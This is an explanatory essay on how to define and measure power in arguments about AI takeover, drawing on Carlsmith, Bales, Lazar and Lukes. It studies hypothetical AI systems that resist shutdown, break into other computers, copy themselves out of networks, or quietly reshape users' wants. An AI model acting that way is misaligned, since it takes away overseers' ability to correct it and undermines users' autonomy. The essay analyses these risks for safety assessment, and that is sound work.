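# How to define and measure power when assessing risks from AI

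## What power means in arguments about AI risk

Power is the central term in a set of arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could permanently harm humanity. In these arguments, a capable AI system pursues a goal its makers did not want and gathers money, computing capacity or influence until people can no longer correct it. Writers call this loss of human power disempowerment. The strength of the arguments depends a good deal on what counts as power and on how anyone could tell that an AI system has or seeks it.

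Carlsmith (2021) gives a leading version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The argument has six premises. Carlsmith first estimated a chance of about 5 percent that all six would come true by 2070, and a year later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, condenses the reasoning into four steps. First, some AI systems will soon be capable enough to threaten humanity as a whole. Second, some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals. Third, some of these systems will seek power to achieve their goals. Fourth, their success will permanently disempower humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

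The usual explanation for why conflicting goals would lead to power-seeking is instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that they would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that runs a company's supply chain. The system has reason to line up backup suppliers, keep its own computing resources, and resist shutdown at busy times, because downtime stops deliveries. A system that manages traffic would have similar reasons, and neither system would need anything like a human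 love of dominance to act on them.

Carlsmith cites an early experiment, as do Grey and Segerie, in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents earned rewards only for hiding or finding one another, yet they learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place. This is modest evidence because, as Carlsmith grants, the environment was very simple, it is unclear how much planning the agents did, and nobody was trying to discourage them from grabbing things.

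Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power would help with many goals with the claim that many agents will pursue it. He notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim than either of these, namely that agents will pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Carlsmith had already responded to a similar objection, that most people do not seem especially hungry for power. He answered that few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This is a fair answer as far as it goes, but it also implies that the usefulness of power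 does not settle who will seek it, since how hard it is to get and the agent's other values matter too.

### Carlsmith's definitions

In a footnote, Carlsmith defines power as something like "the type of thing that helps a wide variety of agents" with many different objectives in a given environment. In the main text, he also explains it in terms of options. The more options an agent has, the more likely it is that one of them leads to an outcome it prefers. He suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking".

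His main worry is misaligned power-seeking, which he defines as "active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power" in ways its designers did not intend, when the system's objectives cause those efforts. Suppose an AI system controls an electricity grid, and a fault in its objectives leads it to supply town A and leave town B without electricity during certain storms. People in town B could be seriously harmed, but the system has not sought power. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or if it resisted engineers' attempts to take it off the grid.

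Both definitions rest on a capability-based conception of power, in which an agent's power is what it can bring about, whether or not it does so. Money in a bank account gives its owner the ability to pursue many objectives, even if she never spends it. Power-seeking is behavior aimed at gaining such abilities. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) describe a person who could become king of the world but declines. They consider him powerful, though less so than an actual king, who can direct resources with less effort.

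If power is defined as whatever helps with many objectives, it is uninformative to say that power helps with many objectives, and Carlsmith himself says that power is useful "almost by definition". The substantive claims are that particular things, such as money or computing capacity, help with many objectives in the world as it is, and that systems which make plans will therefore seek them. Carlsmith likewise treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim. He allows that training might produce a system that plans towards a bad objective without ever considering plans that would gain it power, though he thinks this would be delicate to achieve.

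Levinstein and Rushing argue that "power" refers to three different things in this debate. Resource control is command over things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions. Goal robustness is being well placed to reach one's own goal when circumstances change. For example, if two travellers take the same bus to the airport, the one with money for a taxi is better placed if the bus breaks down. Goal-agnostic power is being well placed to reach many different goals, as judged by an observer who does not know which goal the agent has. This notion is the closest to Carlsmith's footnote. An agent can have one of these without the others. The President of the United States controls enormous resources, but the office would hinder someone who wanted to play professional baseball. Levinstein and Rushing think a capable AI system with a goal will predictably want goal robustness,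 but that it is much less clear whether it will try to take control of resources people need. A measure of goal-agnostic power is therefore weak evidence about resource control, which is what makes the risk argument frightening.

Political theorists also distinguish power-to, the ability to bring about outcomes, from power-over, the ability to get another person to act as they otherwise would not. Carlsmith defines power as power-to, but his conclusion concerns power over humans, so he also has to show that what the system gains comes at people's expense. Sometimes it would not. To borrow an example from Levinstein and Rushing, control of one of Jupiter's moons might matter greatly for some goals without affecting humanity's fate.

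### What a system can do, would do and has done, and what people have lost

Discussions of AI and power often run four questions together. They need different evidence.

A system's capability is what it can do, whether or not it is inclined to do it. A neighbour with a spare key can enter the house next door at any hour, even if she has never thought of doing so. In a later essay on the conditions for power-seeking, Carlsmith similarly distinguishes an AI system's ability to make plans from behaviour that planning actually drives. A language model might be able to write a good plan on request even if its own planning doesn't drive most of its output.

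Propensity is how readily a system does something that it is able to do. Carlsmith's example is an employee who wonders whether to steal from her company by hacking its payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under another name. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught, and how content she is with her present job. Carlsmith admits that he left instrumental convergence too vague in some earlier work, and that one has to weigh the agent's options as a whole, not just find some incentive to seek power.

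The example also shows that propensity and capability are hard to separate in practice. If the theft were certain to succeed, fear of failure would no longer deter the employee. Much of the classic literature assumes an AI system so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such a system would hardly need to worry about failing, and it could probably find a way that it had no moral objection to, so even a slight preference for having the power would be enough to make it act. To argue that a weaker system would try to take over, we need to know much more about its motives. A system's inclinations, measured while it has few opportunities, are therefore an uncertain guide to what it would do with many.

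An AI system's behaviour is what it has done, and a record of behaviour may not show the reasons for it. If a colleague copies the firm's client list on her last day at work, the computer log records the copying, but not whether she meant to take the clients with her or only wanted the addresses for a farewell note. Some definitions depend on these reasons. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, another of Carlsmith's essays, counts an AI system as trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help bring a takeover about. Hadshar found in October 2023 that there were no public empirical examples of misaligned power-seeking by AI systems. This finding about behaviour was only weak evidence about propensity because, as Hadshar points out, the systems of the time may have lacked the general capability or the steady pursuit of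 goals that such behaviour requires.

Assessing what people have lost means measuring an outcome. A driver who has followed her satellite navigation for ten years may lose the ability to cross her own city without it, even though nobody took that ability from her. Grey and Segerie describe similar systemic risks, in which people grow dependent on AI systems, or control over AI becomes concentrated in a few hands, although no single system behaves badly.

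In his 2025 essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says that an AI system has "gone rogue" when it seeks power and neither its user nor its designer intended it to. He does not count voluntary transfers of power as a loss of control. If people willingly handed their companies, courts and armies to AI systems that all behaved as intended, they would not have lost control in his sense, though they might decide very little any more. He does warn that such transfers would make later rogue behaviour more effective. For example, a system that already does most of a laboratory's security work could sabotage that security more easily. An investigator would need to check both whether any AI system had sought power and what power people had lost, because people can lose power without any system seeking it. The philosopher Adam Bales also distinguishes several forms of disempowerment.

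### The Markov decision process

To quantify power as ability, researchers need a precise model of an agent with choices. Most use the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state.

Picture a warehouse robot that can be in three states: at the loading dock, in the storeroom, or off. Time passes in steps, and at each step the robot takes one action, which determines its next state. From the dock it can stay put, drive to the storeroom or switch off. From the storeroom it can stay or drive back to the dock. Once off, it remains off, because the only move from that state leads back to the same state. Models of this kind often represent shutdown in just this way. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and the robot's earlier history makes no difference. (In larger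 models an action may lead to several possible states, each with its own probability.)

A reward function gives each state a number for how well it serves some goal. If the goal is to have the robot in the storeroom, the storeroom might get 1 and the other two states 0. A policy is a rule that names an action for every state, such as "from the dock, drive to the storeroom; from the storeroom, stay; when off, remain off". The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step from now and 0.81 if it comes in two, so a factor close to 1 describes a patient agent. The value of a policy at a given state is the sum of the discounted rewards it collects starting from there, and an optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds.

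The robot's goal in this model comes entirely from the reward function, which the researcher supplies, so shutdown isn't inherently bad. If the researcher assigns a reward of 1 to the off state and 0 to the others, the robot's best policy at the dock is to switch off at once. For this reason, Alexander Turner and colleagues ask how well an agent could do from a state on average over many reward functions. Their measure, POWER, underlies most of the mathematical work on power-seeking.

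### An adviser that changes what its users want

Political theory has an older and broader account of power. Steven Lukes, building on Robert Dahl and on Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, holds that actors exercise power by winning open conflicts, keeping issues and options out of consideration, and shaping what people want and believe. This three-dimensional conception challenges any definition of power based only on resources and options.

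Suppose a woman who wants to stand for her town council asks an AI system for career advice. After a year of conversations, she has lost interest in the council and wants a promotion at her firm, and she spends her evenings working towards it. She could still stand for election, and she has the same savings and legal rights. The adviser has gained no money, computing capacity or protection from shutdown. A count of resources and options would therefore show no change for either of them. Yet the adviser may have influenced her life more than an employer who forbade her to stand, because she would have noticed the employer's influence but not the adviser's.

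A measure of how well she can get what she wants works less well. Suppose she had a 10% chance of winning the seat she used to want and has a 60% chance of getting the promotion she wants now. By that measure, the adviser has made her more powerful, and it would have made her more powerful still by teaching her to want something she already had. Whether it wronged her is a separate question. Preference shaping here means changing what people want or value, by any means. Good teachers do this too, and her new ambition may suit her better than the old one.

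The career adviser's ability to change what people want can count as power under Carlsmith's definition, because it would help with a great many objectives and he lists social influence among the resources useful to a planning system. His 2025 list of power-seeking behaviours also includes manipulating users, but it does so because such behaviours tend to bring the system further power. His 2021 report considers a system that manipulates people's preferences so that they rate its work more highly, and leaves open what kinds of power-seeking would follow. In the career adviser's case, perhaps none would. If its influence stops with the user and serves no further plan, it is hard to say what power it has sought, even though the user has still given up the election.

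## Choosing between power as ability and power in three dimensions

The capability-based and three-dimensional conceptions differ on the career adviser partly because they began as answers to different questions. Philosophers who treat power as an ability want to know what kind of thing power is. The three-dimensional conception grew out of a dispute among American political scientists about who really ran their cities.

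### Power as a disposition

An ability is a disposition, a property defined by what would happen under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even in the cupboard, because it would break if someone dropped it. Likewise, a judge who can pass a death sentence still has that power while on holiday. Peter Morriss defends this kind of view in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, and Lukes (2005) adopts much of it in *Power*.

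Morriss warns against two errors. The exercise fallacy equates power with its use, which would mean that someone who has never won a fight has no power. The vehicle fallacy equates power with the things it works through, such as money, rank or weapons. Lukes illustrates the vehicle fallacy with the United States in Vietnam, which had superior forces but not correspondingly greater power. Both errors are old. The philosopher Anthony Kenny noted that Hume dismissed the distinction between a power and its exercise as frivolous, and that Descartes tried to reduce the powers of bodies to their geometrical properties.

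People can easily make the same mistakes about AI. The fact that a system has never copied itself to another computer is poor evidence that it can't. A system with a large budget has little power if its bank blocks every payment. Resources are still useful evidence of power if the analyst compares them with what others have. A bidder with a million pounds is powerful at an auction where nobody else has more than a thousand, but not at one where everyone else has ten million.

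Morriss also distinguishes ability from ableness, his term for what someone can do in their actual circumstances. If the rest of a committee is evenly split, the last member can decide the vote, but she couldn't if the others agreed. An ability holds across a range of circumstances. Suppose an AI system could copy itself out of a company's network only because an engineer had left a password in a shared file. The engineer could quickly end that ableness by changing the password. A system that could copy itself out of most companies' networks would have an ability, which would be much more worrying.

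The choice between versions of the concept also depends on what it is for, and Morriss describes three uses. In practical life, people want to know what others could do for them or to them. Brian Barry remarked that the powerful people in any society must include those the CIA would want to bribe. In moral life, power bears on responsibility, since someone who could not have prevented an accident has an excuse. People also use the concept to evaluate societies, by asking how far their members can meet their own needs and how free they are from the power of others. Morriss thinks a society deserves condemnation if its arrangements leave people powerless, even if nobody intended this.

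Lukes agrees that it is a mistake to assume that when people lack power, somebody must have taken it from them. He calls this the paranoid fallacy. But he doubts that powerlessness and domination are as separate as Morriss makes them. In a large city, the uncoordinated decisions of renters, lenders, developers and planners may leave many people without a decent home they can afford. In Lukes's view, politicians who could remedy this and do not are powerful and share the responsibility, even though no one planned it. Most writing on AI takeover is about the practical question of what a system could do to people, which suits a conception of power as ability. Growing dependence on AI systems looks more like the housing case.

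### From winning decisions to shaping wants

In the 1950s, C. Wright Mills argued that a small elite held the commanding positions in American society, and Floyd Hunter described a similar elite in one city. Robert Dahl objected that neither had examined a series of actual decisions to see whether the supposed elite got its way against opposition. In 1957, he proposed that one actor, A, has power over another, B, insofar as A can make B do things that B would not have done anyway. The word "can" makes this a definition of power as an ability, but later in the same article Dahl described power as a successful attempt to do this, and he went on to study successes. In New Haven, he recorded who won and who lost decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and found that different people prevailed in each field.

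In "The Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that this method missed disputes that never came to a decision. They argued that A also has power over B if A strengthens values and procedures that confine public debate to issues harmless to A. They borrowed E. E. Schattschneider's phrase "the mobilization of bias" for the way any form of organization brings some conflicts into politics and keeps others out. They called a decision a "nondecision" if it thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. A nondecision can stop a demand before anyone voices it, keep it from reaching the people who would decide on it, or ruin it when officials come to carry it out. They described how Baltimore's mayor and business leaders deflected Black residents' demands by making certain appointments and setting up task forces on poverty. Matthew Crenson later applied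 the idea to air pollution.

Bachrach and Baratz held that an investigator must find a grievance, open or covert, before speaking of a nondecision. If everybody seems content, they argued, the investigator has to presume that people agree. They added that whether such agreement is genuine might be a question for a philosopher.

Lukes took up that question in 1974, in the first edition of his book. He argued that A may exercise power over B by shaping what B wants, and that the most effective use of power is to prevent conflict from arising. Even without brainwashing, control of information, the mass media and ordinary upbringing can lead people to accept their place because they cannot imagine another, or because they think it natural or ordained by God. He found evidence for this in Dahl's own book, which describes how the people of New Haven in the early nineteenth century believed, as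 their patrician rulers did, that the patricians had a right to govern.

Lukes also dropped the assumption that power must be deliberate or belong to individuals. A company or a political party can keep an issue out of politics through inertia. But he insisted that those who exercise power could have acted differently and could have found out the consequences of their actions, because saying that someone has power partly means holding them responsible. If social structure fixed everything in advance, no one would have power in his sense.

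His 1974 definition was that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. To apply it, a researcher needs a counterfactual, a claim about what B would otherwise have thought or done. In an open conflict, the researcher can infer this from what B wanted. If B wanted the factory closed and A kept it open, the researcher can reasonably assume that B would have closed it. When B has no contrary wish, the researcher must find other grounds for the counterfactual and also explain how A prevented B from thinking differently. In the career adviser's case, the researcher would have to show that the woman would otherwise have kept wanting to stand for the council, and identify what in a year of conversations changed her mind.

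The case is harder if her employer was also discouraging her, and either the adviser or the employer alone would have been enough to change her mind. Then neither made the difference, since removing just one of them would not have changed the result. Lukes still says that both exercised power, in what he calls the operative sense. He reserves the effective sense for cases where someone's action changes the outcome. This matters when multiple AI systems, newspapers and schools give millions of people similar advice, because a test that removes one influence at a time could find that none of them had any effect.

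### What Lukes changed in 2005

In the second edition, Lukes called his 1974 definition of power a mistake. He now wrote that power is a capacity, which its holder may never need to use. A person can also be powerful by advancing other people's interests, as a good teacher or the conductor of an orchestra does. His earlier definition covered only domination, or more exactly the ways in which the powerful get others to comply with it. He also admitted that he had treated each person as having a single set of interests, when most people have several that conflict.

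Lukes later redefined power in social life as the ability to bring about significant effects, by furthering one's own interests or by affecting those of others for better or worse. Under this definition, power over other people (power-over) is one kind of power to bring about effects (power-to). Spinoza had separate Latin words for the two: *potentia*, the power of things to exist and act, and *potestas*, the power in which one person holds another. Lukes defined domination as the ability to constrain other people's choices in ways that hinder them from living as their own nature and judgment dictate.

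The dispute between the two conceptions is therefore now about which abilities count as power and whether interests belong in the definition. It is no longer about whether power is an ability or the exercise of one.

On Lukes's broad view of power, an agent has more power, other things being equal, if it can prevail on more issues and in more kinds of circumstances. Its power also includes some effects it did not intend, and is greater still if it does not need to act at all. Under an authoritarian government, for example, journalists may censor themselves without being ordered to. Brian Barry and Keith Dowding would call someone who benefits in this way, without intending it or doing anything to bring it about, lucky rather than powerful. The difference would matter if engineers left a faulty AI system running because they expected customers to complain about losing it. Barry and Dowding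 would call the system lucky because it has done nothing to protect itself, but it may be powerful on Lukes's view. An analyst who wants to know whether people can still correct the system has good reason to prefer Lukes's view.

A definition of power as bare ability can leave out interests if the question is only whether an agent can bring about one given result. Interests become relevant when someone wants to compare the power of two agents. Lukes points out that he can move air by speaking, but nobody would count this towards his power. Similarly, a judge who can impose a death sentence has more power than one who cannot, even if the other judge has a wider range of lesser sentences. Suppose one AI system can choose among a thousand colour schemes for a hospital's website, and another can only turn the ventilators on or off. An analyst who counted possible outcomes would rank the website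 system far higher. To correct this, the analyst has to weight the outcomes, and the obvious weights depend on how much each outcome matters to somebody. Counting all outcomes equally is also a choice of weights, though it looks more neutral.

### Who decides what people really want

The most disputed part of the 1974 book was its idea of real interests, meaning what a person would want if they were better informed and more independent. Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, had already made the main objection in 1963. He argued that if an analyst may assign real interests to a class of people, she can accuse its members of false consciousness whenever they disagree with her, and then nothing they say or do could prove her wrong. Raymond Wolfinger argued that if a theory predicts that people will rebel and they don't, either somebody's power prevented them or the theory was wrong, and he saw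 no way to tell which.

Lukes replied that the difficulty of showing that power is at work does not prove that it is absent. This is true, but the same reply would protect any claim that is hard to test. His better reply was that B, rather than A or the analyst, decides what B's real interests are, by choosing under conditions of relative autonomy and, in particular, independently of A's power. A claim about real interests then becomes a prediction that B would choose differently without A's influence, and evidence could count against it.

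The reply works well where an influence can be taken away. If workers who have praised their employer for years join a union the month after he sells the firm, their earlier praise looks doubtful. The reply works less well for the career adviser. If the woman stops consulting it for six months, her employer, friends and political party will still influence her, and none of them is neutral. She also cannot return to the state of mind she was in before the conversations. If she still prefers the promotion, the adviser's influence may have lasted, or she may have sensibly changed her mind.

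Another possible explanation is what Jon Elster calls adaptive preference formation. People sometimes stop wanting what they cannot get, like the fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. The woman had only a 10% chance of winning the seat, so her ambition might have faded without anyone exercising power over her. Elster thinks such adjustments come from within the mind and tries to separate them sharply from the effects of power. Lukes rejects this separation, but he can still accept that people adapt their wants in this way. An investigator who found that the woman's wants had changed would still have to rule out this explanation before attributing the change to power.

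The appeal to real interests can also excuse paternalism, since a ruler may claim to know what his subjects would want if they understood. Lukes considered saying that everyone has a real interest in their own autonomy, so overruling people's objections can never be in their real interests. This would block the excuse, but it would also count nearly all influence over unwilling people as power. He preferred to allow that A might act in B's real interests against B's present wishes, and to say that A's power ends once B recognizes those interests. Requiring B to recognize them is again the safeguard against paternalism.

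By 2005, Lukes had set out other ways of understanding interests. They may be preferences, including those that people hide or only half express. They may be the things almost anyone needs to pursue a life of their own, such as health, food, shelter and personal security. Or they may be whatever makes a particular life go well. Basic needs, the second of these, do not depend on what people say they want. Smoke from a factory harms a man with asthma even if he campaigns to keep the factory open. But considering basic needs settles few of the cases that worry people about persuasive AI, because the woman will be equally healthy and well fed whether she sits on the council or in a better office. Lukes concedes that judgments about interests are moral and political, and that reasonable people who agree on the facts may still disagree about who has power. An analyst who relies on real interests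 should therefore state which idea of interests she is using.

Persuasion by argument is hard to classify as power. If A gives B good reasons and B changes course, A has caused the change, yet B has accepted the reasons freely. Lukes was inclined to say both that this is power and that it is not, and he saw no way to resolve the conflict. So an analyst can't infer domination just because A shaped B's preferences. She has to look at how A did it and how it affected B's judgment, which practical tests for wrongful changes of preference try to assess.

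### Consent that may be an act

The anthropologist and political scientist James Scott challenged the third dimension on the opposite grounds to Polsby, who had wanted analysts to take people at their word. Scott thought that subordinate people often do not mean what they say, and that they are hiding resistance. His *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* draws mainly on slavery, serfdom, untouchability and colonial rule. Slaves and peasants acted out deference and gratitude in front of their masters, as in the Ethiopian proverb Scott took as his motto: "When the great lord passes, the wise peasant bows deeply and silently farts." Among themselves, in what Scott calls the hidden transcript, they mocked their masters and imagined their positions reversed.

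Scott distinguishes two theories of false consciousness. In the thick theory, people come to believe in the values that justify their subordination. In the thin theory, they only come to see it as inevitable. He thinks the evidence counts against both, at least for the societies he studied. Lukes answers that Scott's evidence comes from openly coercive settings, where people have the most to gain by pretending and the least reason to be convinced. Sincere acceptance may be more common where domination is milder and harder to see. The same person may also partly pretend and partly believe. Scott allowed for exceptions, such as when people have a real chance of rising out of their low position.

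Lukes seems right that Scott has not shown the third dimension to be rare everywhere, but Scott's warning about evidence still applies. If an employer installs an AI system to monitor its staff and then has the system ask them whether they like it, their approval is very weak evidence. The system may have changed their minds, they may be afraid of it, or they may be happy with it, and these possibilities call for quite different responses.

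Michel Foucault went further than Lukes and held that power helps to form the people who are subject to it. Prisons, schools and clinics train people to watch and correct themselves by standards of what is normal, until they want to be the kind of person those standards describe. Foucault's more extreme statements left no part of the person outside power, and some of his followers concluded that the idea of a free and rational agent is a product of domination. If that were true, power could not be measured, because there would be no independent wants to compare with the ones that power had shaped. Lukes thinks the extreme claim owes more to rhetoric than to evidence. He notes that Foucault later described power as exercised only over free subjects, and kept the word "domination" for relations so fixed and one-sided that they leave very little freedom. Foucault's observation that people may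 police themselves and experience it as being in control is still useful.

### How writers on AI have used these ideas

Some work on AI already combines the two conceptions. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales adopts Carlsmith's definition for the power of AI systems but uses three richer concepts to describe human disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over people, so a basketball coach who directs a team with its consent does not dominate it. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build good lives for themselves. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over how civilization develops. Separating these concepts helps because an AI system can gain ability without causing all three. For example, it could take over the major decisions of government and still leave people with food, friends and meaningful work.

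Bales's definition of domination, which draws on Philip Pettit, requires only the ability to control people. He thinks that very capable AI systems in charge of armies and economies would plausibly dominate people even if they never gave an order, so he concentrates on whether they would actively use their control. In a footnote citing Lukes, Bales observes that AI systems might direct civilization indirectly by shaping what people believe and want. He says that this would not be disenfranchisement, though it raises similar issues. That follows from his definition, since people would still make the decisions. But if their decisions reliably followed the wants that AI systems had given them, they would seem to have influence in form only.

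*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) focuses on power-over and describes three ways to exercise it: affecting someone's interests directly, altering their options, and influencing their beliefs and desires. Suppose Alice wants Bob to reveal his firm's secrets. She can threaten to have his arm broken, which changes his options, or show him evidence that disclosure would benefit society, which changes his beliefs and perhaps his desires. AI systems make all three easier. Algorithms already help decide who gets a loan, which actions a website permits, and which posts a person sees.

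An advantage of Lazar's scheme over Lukes's 1974 definition is that an analyst can look for influence over beliefs and desires without first settling what people's real interests are. Under Lazar's scheme, Alice exercises power over Bob even if the evidence she shows him is true and he is better off for having seen it. Whether her power is objectionable is a separate question, so finding that she has power does not establish harm.

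Lazar also proposes dimensions for comparing cases of power-over. Degree is how large and robust the effects on a person are, scope is how much of that person's life they reach, and concentration is how many people are subject to the same agent. Very small effects on many people can add up. In an evenly divided country, a system that shifts each voter by a fraction of a per cent has a great deal of power over the election, even though it has hardly any over each voter.

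He then asks whether the system has this power or only the company behind it. His rough answer is that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, can do otherwise, and is not under some other agent's effective control. A program that follows fixed rules is a tool of whoever installed it. Lazar thinks dialogue agents such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clearly exercise power over their users. The condition about control makes this less clear than he suggests. A developer that can retrain or withdraw its chatbot has considerable control over it, although it can't supervise each conversation. In many cases, the developer and the chatbot may each have some of the power.

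An earlier article, *The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), divides the power of AI into three levels, presented as roughly matching Lukes's dimensions. The levels are power over individuals and groups in everyday activities, power over the direction in which societies develop, and power that threatens humanity's existence. The match is very rough, because the levels differ in how much is at stake, whereas Lukes's dimensions differ in how power works. For example, a chatbot that changes one person's ambitions belongs to Lukes's third dimension although it would not threaten humanity, and a military AI system that defeats an army in open battle belongs to his first although the battle might threaten it.

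### Choosing a conception for the analysis of AI risk

Defining power as ability has two large advantages for assessing risks from AI. Researchers can formalize this definition, for instance as a Markov decision process, and calculate what an agent could bring about. They can also detect an ability before anyone uses it. If an evaluator finds in a laboratory that a system can break into other computers, its developer can act before anyone is harmed. By contrast, a researcher who looks for changes in what people want will usually find evidence of influence only after it has worked.

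The three-dimensional conception is better for identifying influence that leaves people's resources and options unchanged. It covers the woman's lost interest in the council, as well as simpler cases. Suppose she asks the adviser for ways to spend her evenings, and it lists a language course, a gym and extra work for her firm, but never standing for election. The law still allows her to stand and nobody has tried to change her mind, but the adviser has used the second dimension of power by keeping an option out of consideration. This conception therefore suits questions about what people have lost. However, the analyst must make a claim about what somebody would otherwise have thought and, eventually, about their interests.

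A defender of the capability-based conception may answer that it already includes all this, because changing minds is an ability. This is right as a point about definitions, and critics cannot fairly say that a broad idea of ability excludes preference shaping. Carlsmith's definition allows for it, and Lukes now describes power in all its dimensions as a capacity. Even Dahl's 1957 definition has room for the third dimension if "do" covers thinking and wanting, as Lukes takes it to.

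However, the measures in use are narrower than the definition. A formal model contains only what the researcher writes into its states. If a model of the career adviser records only resources and options, the year of conversations ends in the same state it began in. A researcher could add "wants the council seat" and "wants the promotion" to the states, and the model would then show that the adviser can bring about either want. But a person's wants are much harder to list than a robot's position in a warehouse, and most models leave them out.

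Adding them solves only part of the problem, because it shows a gain for the adviser but no loss for the woman. An average over many possible goals doesn't depend on which goal is hers, and a measure based on her present goal makes her look better off, so neither counts the election she gave up as a loss. To count it, the researcher would have to record her earlier goal and give it some weight.

A measure of ability also gives the same score to a patient teacher and a skilled manipulator who can change the same number of minds by the same amount. This is acceptable for an early warning, because a system that can teach might also be used to manipulate, but not for judging what has happened to people. A developer deciding whether to release the career adviser has good reason to measure how far it can change its users' ambitions. To find out whether it has wronged this particular woman, somebody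 would have to ask what she wanted before the conversations began, how the adviser changed her mind, and what she thinks of that now that she knows.

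## Stating whose power is measured, over what, and against which baseline

Two evaluators can agree on what power is and still report opposite results about the same AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the payments company Klarna, which reported in 2024 that a customer-service assistant built by OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. The assistant resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff, and Klarna slowed its hiring. Service on unusual problems then became so poor that the chief executive admitted the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. An evaluator would have found that the assistant gave people more power if she studied customers with simple questions, and less if she studied customers with difficult ones. A measurement of power therefore means little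 unless the evaluator states whose power it is, what it is power over, whether unused power counts, and which baseline she chose.

### Whose power

An AI system can gain power-to without anyone losing power. In Bales's example, a researcher cures cancer and becomes rich, and the patients can also do more than before. Domination always comes at someone's expense, but instrumental convergence predicts only that AI systems will seek power-to. The argument that AI would disempower humans therefore needs further premises.

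Bales assumes that AI systems will acquire a great deal of power-to and that their goals will not include respect for human flourishing. He then asks what else would have to be true for people to suffer each of his three forms of disempowerment.

AI systems would dominate people only if they had a reason to control them. They might want human labour, or want to avoid being shut down. Both reasons apply only in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone of capability. A weaker system could not control people, while a much stronger one could do the work better itself, and people could not threaten it. Bales allows that this zone may not exist. The argument that systems would dominate people is also simplest if force works better than trade, but it may not. War damages even the winner, and people who benefit from trading with a system have a reason to leave it running.

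Incapacitation, the loss of people's capacity to build good lives, does not depend on the Goldilocks zone, because a system could take the land and materials people need without controlling anyone. Bales thinks this is most likely if the system has a broadly scoped goal, one that covers long periods and large scales. A trading system built to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, has such a goal, while a system that advises on one trade in the next minute does not. Disenfranchisement, humanity's loss of influence over how civilization develops, also depends largely on broad goals, since a system with a small task has little reason to steer civilization. But disenfranchised people could still live good lives. For example, humanity might keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems built a civilization across the rest of the galaxy.

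Bales considers the existing arguments for these premises speculative. A laboratory test might show that a system can acquire money and computing capacity, but not that it has broad goals or that force would serve it better than trade. Such a test measures the system's power but not human disempowerment.

Bales says in a footnote that much of his discussion also applies to preference shaping, but the premise about force and trade seems not to. People who already share a system's goals will work towards them without threats or wages, and they will not try to switch it off. Preference shaping needs to be measured separately because the argument that it reduces human influence could rest on fewer premises.

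People can also lose power that no AI system gains. Chin and colleagues point out that fake evidence is easy to generate and hard to check, so courts may lose some of their ability to establish the facts. In other cases, the power goes to other people. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe a head of state who no longer needs the generals and officials who might have removed him, because loyal AI systems carry out his orders. An evaluator who tested those systems for disobedience would find none, even though almost everyone in the country had lost power.

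### Over what

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. On this definition, a claim about control has to specify who has it and at what level. A delivery driver who steals his parcels controls his own goal, while his employer has lost control of its deliveries. A tourist stuck in traffic loses control over catching her flight, but if she can book a later one, she keeps control over the larger goal of enjoying her holiday.

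They apply the definition to individuals, to coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and to humanity as a whole, which has no central authority and whose goals emerge from what billions of people do. Results at one scale can't be added up to give the result at the next. Suppose each of ten banks wrongly approves a certain kind of bad loan 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten approve the same bad loan is one in ten billion. If they all adopt one AI model that errs 5% of the time, each bank makes half as many mistakes, but the chance that all ten make the same mistake rises to 5%. Chin and colleagues worry about this kind of shared failure because, by one estimate, three companies supplied 88% of the business market for language model access in late 2025.

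Evaluators also can't infer much about someone's power over her life from how well she does one task. Few people today can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but people can light fires more easily than their ancestors could because they can buy matches. Losing a skill reduces someone's power over her life if she still needs the skill and cannot rely on its replacement. Evaluators should therefore state whether they are measuring what people can do with the AI system or without it.

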